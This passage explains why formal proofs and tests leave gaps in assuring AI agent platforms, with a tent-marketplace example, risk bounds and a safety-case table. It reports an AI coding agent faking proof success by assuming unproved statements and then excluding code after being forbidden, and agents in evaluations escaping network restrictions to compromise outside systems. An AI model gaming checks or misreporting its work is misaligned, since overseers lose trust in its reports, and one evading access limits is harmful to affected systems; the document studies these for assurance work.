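Otherwise, someone has to test the agent in auctions with assigned values. Even if all thirty bids in a test are truthful, the agent's failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at the 95% confidence level. Llama 4 Scout's thirty truthful bids were also all made with a value of 90, so they are weak evidence of how it would bid with a value of 8.

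## What a passed check leaves unproved

The proof that truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction is correct, but it didn't predict Llama 3.1's bids because it covers what bidders gain, not how they choose. Other formal guarantees have similar gaps. Each combines a property, a model of the system, assumptions about everything outside the model, and a proof, any of which can appear correct and still fail on the platform.

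### The parts of a guarantee

Suppose a platform holds customers' money and wants to pay a merchant only after the customer has received the tent. Let

- *S* be the set of executions that the running platform can produce,
- *M* the set that its model can produce,
- *F* the set that satisfies the formal property, and
- *R* the set in which no merchant is in fact paid too early.

The platform wants *S* ⊆ *R*. A formal guarantee gets there through the chain

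*S* ⊆ *M* ⊆ *F* ⊆ *R*.

The proof establishes only *M* ⊆ *F*. It does not establish that the model includes everything the real platform can do (*S* ⊆ *M*), which depends on assumptions about the network, the hardware and the agents, or that the formal property excludes every execution the operator wants to exclude (*F* ⊆ *R*).

| Part | On paper | On the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The platform pays only after a *goods* message | The merchant sends *goods* without shipping anything |
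| Model | The server handles one payment at a time | The server handles two at once |
| Assumption | Every message arrives exactly once | A payment order arrives twice, and the merchant gets 240 euros |
| Proof | The proof checker accepts it | The proof checker has a bug |

### Correct proofs of the wrong property

*The Prover Is the Judge* describes security software that still contained defects after a proof tool had proved all 49,280 required statements about it. In one program, the AI coding agent had swapped two fields in the formula that derives encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so every proof succeeded. The opening handshake with OpenSSH, an independent program, also seemed to work, but the first encrypted packet failed. Another routine was correct for the smallest size of key material but wrong for larger ones, and only the standard test data for those larger sizes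 revealed the error.

The coding agent also cheated on some proofs. When it couldn't prove certain statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After the developer forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from the proof instead. A platform that accepts proofs from outside developers therefore has to check what each proof assumes and which code it excludes.

A property can also be so weak that almost any program satisfies it. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) lists 80 problems in the reference specifications of a set of programming tasks. One specification was meant to require a program to swap upper-case and lower-case letters, but because it was missing parentheses, a program that returned its input unchanged would pass.

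Winikoff (2010), in *Assurance of Agent Systems*, gives an example in which both the property and the assumptions are at fault. A robot has to collect the rubbish on a grid and take it to bins. Let *h* be the amount it is carrying and *w*(ℓ) the amount it believes is at location ℓ, where an unexplored location counts as one unit more than the largest possible amount. Winikoff's proof uses the measure

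*h*/2 + Σ *w*(ℓ).

Picking up a unit of rubbish lowers the sum by 1 and raises *h*/2 by only a half. Dropping rubbish in a bin lowers *h*, and inspecting an unexplored location lowers its *w*. Moving leaves the measure unchanged, but one of the other actions always follows a move. The measure therefore falls until it reaches zero, when the robot is carrying nothing and believes the grid is clean.

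The proof depends on the unstated assumptions that the grid has a bin and that the robot's beliefs are correct. In tests, a robot that wrongly believed a location was clean stopped with rubbish still there, and one that wrongly believed a location was dirty kept trying to pick up rubbish that didn't exist. A platform that proves "every paid order has a *goods* message" has the same problem if those messages can be false.

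### Models and assumptions that don't match the running system

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications or their tests, and three were in the verification tools.

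The proof for one system, Chapar, relied on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates in a way that allows packets to get lost or arrive twice. A duplicate of an old update could overwrite a newer one. If a merchant on a marketplace raised the price of a tent from 100 to 120 euros, a repeated packet could set it back to 100. The proof would still be valid for a network that never repeats packets.

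The proofs were still useful. Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves, whereas mature systems without proofs had many. They concluded that testing should focus on where verified and unverified code meet, and built tests that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Developers can narrow the gap between model and code, but some of it usually remains. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes a boundary around an AI agent, with a proof that covers every action the agent could request. Machine-checked proofs link an abstract safety rule to a detailed model and then to program code, which a compiler turns into Python. The guarantee still depends on an explicit assumption that events in the model match what happens outside the program.

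Another method compares the model with recorded traces of the running system. If the model can't produce a recorded trace, then *S* ⊆ *M* is false. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that this was more systematic and efficient than aligning the model with the code by hand. But matching every recorded trace doesn't prove that the model covers behavior that wasn't recorded, just as a record with no violations doesn't prove that an agent conforms.

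Relying on a checked proof also means assuming that the proof checker works correctly. In July 2026, *The Lean Language Reference* (Lean, 2026) reported a bug in the kernel, the core program that checks Lean proofs. A malicious program could make the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, and therefore of any statement. This matters on an open platform because the developer who supplies the proof may want to deceive the platform. A second, independent checker didn't have the same bug, but a researcher showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in the second checker. Developers had fixed both bugs by the end of July.

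Verified code also depends on software that the proof doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test that fed large numbers of generated inputs to a verified version of zlib, a compression library. The program wrote past the end of a memory area because of a fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses.

### What testing gives instead

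Tests exercise the real system, including its network layer and runtime, but they cover only some executions. If each trial has an independent probability *p* of a violation, the probability of *n* trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability is 5%. For large *n*, it is about

*p* = 3/*n*.

| Trials, all without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate | Violations this allows in a million interactions |
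|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the bound, or even zero. The bound means that a system with a failure rate above it would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such test series.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably less than one per million miles. At 95% confidence, however, the upper bound on that rate is about three per million miles. They also point out that the result may stop holding if other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

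The formula assumes that the trials resemble later use, and this assumption fails when an adversary chooses the cases. Suppose a gate should block payments above 200 euros but reads "1.200", the German way of writing 1,200, as 1.2. If one payment in 10,000 has this format, a test of 3,000 random payments has a 74% chance of missing the fault. An attacker who discovers it can write every amount this way, and the gate will fail every time. The bound of 0.1% was correct for ordinary customers but does not hold for this attacker. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that testers spent several months on ChatGPT, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release.

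The bound also does not apply if the agent recognises the tests or changes after them, for example by switching to a new language model. After a change, the platform can still use the earlier trials as evidence about the unchanged parts, such as the code that calculates prices, but it has not tested the changed agent as a whole.

Test results are also hard to combine. Winikoff notes that if developers test two stages of a task separately, the first stage may end in a situation in which they never tested the second. Developers can combine proofs if the result of one stage guarantees everything the proof for the next stage assumes.

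### Translating written rules into formal ones

Most of a platform's rules start as ordinary sentences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that a program outside the language model should enforce security rules, which requires someone to translate those sentences into a formal policy. The natural test of a translation is whether the text *N* and the policy *P* allow and forbid the same actions in every state the system can reach.

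Nobody can check this directly, because *N* is ambiguous. For example, a company might tell its purchasing agent to "make small purchases from trusted merchants without asking". A program can check whether an amount is within 200 euros and whether a merchant is on a list, but the instruction contains neither the limit nor the list. Even after the company supplies them, it is unclear whether the 200 euros includes shipping, and whether the agent may split a 300-euro order into two payments of 150.

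A language model could compare *N* with *P*, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that any such automatic judgement is itself probabilistic. The model has to interpret the same ambiguous text and may make the same mistake as the translator. If 98% of the policies it approves match the text's meaning, a company can be at most 98% confident that a given approved policy does. Even a perfect proof that the gate enforces the policy can't raise that limit, because the gate would enforce a mistranslated policy just as reliably.

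The paper divides the remaining research into three problems. The first is to define terms that the text leaves open, such as "trusted". The second is to restrict the forms of text and policy, which might make the comparison more reliable. The third is to find translation methods that limit how far the policy can differ from the text, including when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task.

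*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested two language models on 303 logic problems and found that a model used as a judge sometimes missed changes to the premises. People miss such errors too. In *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) describes an inequality that the AI system AlphaProof quickly proved. An AI coding assistant had written the formal version, which passed Lean's checks for correct form but treated *n*^(3/2) as *n*¹ because whole-number division rounds 3/2 down to 1. Tao thought the likely cause was that he hadn't reviewed the formal version carefully enough.

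Translating a whole situation into a model is even harder. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, had five language models turn descriptions of simple games into formal models with players, states and actions. Of 135 models, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 exactly matched the researchers' reference. The most common error was added structure. Some of the differences may be harmless, since two people can divide the same game into states differently. But passing the check is little evidence that a model describes the right game.

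According to *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), proof can't in general establish that a formal version of a rule matches the natural-language original, so an authorised person has to accept the formal version. This problem can disappear if the original rule is formal. For example, if a platform's official rule is a schema that limits an order to between 1 and 50 tents, a program can enforce the schema directly, without any translation. A platform can reduce the problem by publishing formal rules as the binding version, although customers then need a reliable explanation of what they are agreeing to.

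### An assurance argument for the purchase platform

Winikoff recommends safety cases, in which a developer states a claim about a system and supports each step of the argument with evidence and explicit assumptions. The claim should concern the real world. For the purchase platform, it could be that a customer who pays for a tent receives the tent or gets the money back.

The platform holds the money until delivery. Under the corrected rule, it refunds the customer only if the carrier has no parcel after ten days. A gate controls payouts to merchants, and an SDK handles the messages. A monitor compares payouts with the carrier's own records and reports any order still open after 30 days so that staff can settle it.

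| Step in the argument | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The formal rules express the promise to customers | Staff compare the rules with the terms of sale, using sample orders | Assumed |
| Under the protocol, every order ends in a delivery and a payout or in a refund, unless the parcel is stuck with the carrier | A model checker explores all states | Proved for the model |
| The gate pays a merchant only after a delivery confirmation for the same order, and only once | A program verifier checks the gate's code | Proved for the code |
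| The SDK passes on confirmations with the right order number | 3,000 varied messages without an error | Tested |
| Every payout goes through the gate, one at a time | Staff review access to the bank account and try to bypass the gate | Assumed |
| The compiler, the runtime and the payment service carry out the gate's decisions correctly | Their past reliability | Assumed |
| A delivery confirmation means that the customer has the right item | 300 test purchases without an error | Tested |
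| The monitor reports stuck orders and wrong payouts | Staff plant errors and count how many it reports | Tested |
| Staff settle the reported orders correctly | Records of earlier cases | Assumed |

The two proofs rule out many possible errors, but the conclusion also depends on all the other steps. The prevention proof assumes that nothing bypasses the gate, and capable agents can make that assumption false. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got around restrictions on their network access. They sent requests through a shared service for downloading software packages, which the restrictions didn't cover, and compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

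The tests allow a rough estimate of the remaining risk. At 95% confidence, the SDK attaches a confirmation to the wrong order in at most about 1,000 of a million purchases. If the monitor misses 5% of the resulting wrong payouts, up to about 50 go unnoticed. This estimate assumes that the monitor's errors are independent of the SDK's. If the monitor gets its order numbers through the same SDK, it may miss all 1,000 errors, so it should read the carrier's records by a separate route.

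The 300 test purchases can't rule out a much larger number of failures, up to about 10,000 wrong or empty parcels in a million. The monitor can't detect these, because the carrier's records correctly show that a parcel arrived. More test purchases, or a right to dispute an order before the payout, would strengthen the claim considerably, while another proof about the gate would hardly help.

Winikoff also proposes checking whether the proofs and tests support each other by moving from tests to proofs in small steps, changing one thing at a time. For the robot, 100 random tests found only two kinds of error, while 1,000 found four. Running the program from all 35.84 million starting positions within narrow limits found the same four, or five when grids without bins were included. A simpler model had essentially the same faults, which disappeared once Winikoff added the missing assumptions.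 The platform could check its gate the same way by running every possible sequence for two small orders through both the model and the real code. Any difference would mean that one of them has an error.

### How much proof to demand

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to supply quantitative guarantees. In their approach, called guaranteed safe AI, a *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* shows that the system meets the specification according to the model. They compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

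Critics doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to machines in the physical world. Engineers verified that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but had no proof that it would land. He cites an analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of such a mission. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that someone would still have to show that a world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

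The advocates reply that a model can be correct without being exact. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. A model of the marketplace doesn't have to predict whether a merchant will ship, as long as it allows for both possibilities. A monitor can also compare the model with what happens and switch to a more cautious mode when the two differ. The guarantee may only limit the probability that something goes wrong, not rule it out.

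Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most *ε* per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with a probability of at least (1 − *ε*)ⁿ. With *ε* at 0.01% per order, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 orders and 37% for 10,000. The calculation needs a trustworthy value for *ε*, which has to come from observation or judgement.

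Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, but it doesn't make them true. They also argue that if AI systems can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. However, such a model might exist only inside an AI system, in a form that people can't inspect. They acknowledge that models of human behaviour may involve a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding.

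Part of the dispute is about what advocates have promised. One comment on Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that he criticises the idea of simulating whole human bodies to prove DNA sequences harmless, when the proposals included narrower checks, such as machines that can't make certain pathogens. Another argues that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. This is also the usual way around Rice's theorem. A platform can design its own gate and accounts this way, but it can't redesign the merchants, carriers and customers.

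Proofs and formal models now take much less human effort to produce. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, one program took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. *Specula* (2026) automatically built formal models of 48 real systems and found 249 bugs, 207 of them new. But a proof doesn't show that the property proved is the right one. In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British research programme on such guarantees, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving. The programme had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. It now considers timely international agreement less likely and puts more effort into tools and making society more resilient. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025)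 judged that existing methods couldn't give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced AI systems.

Winikoff argued in 2010 that verification alone is too narrow. He cites a study of about 1,100 computer-related accidental deaths up to 1992. Faulty interaction between people and computers caused more than 90% of them, and software bugs no more than 3%. The figures are old and exclude harm other than deaths, but they show how little a proof about code may contribute if the main danger isn't in the code. He still sees a use for proofs, because tests can't cover the enormous number of ways agents can behave. He wants developers to estimate the risks and choose evidence that matches them.

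The operator of the purchase platform should demand a proof for the gate, because a fault in it could misdirect the money for every order and the gate is small enough to verify. A fault in one merchant's agent might cost a customer 120 euros, which the platform can refund from the merchant's deposit. Tests, a limit on order size and a monitor are probably enough for merchants' agents, unless many merchants use the same agent software and could all fail on the same day.
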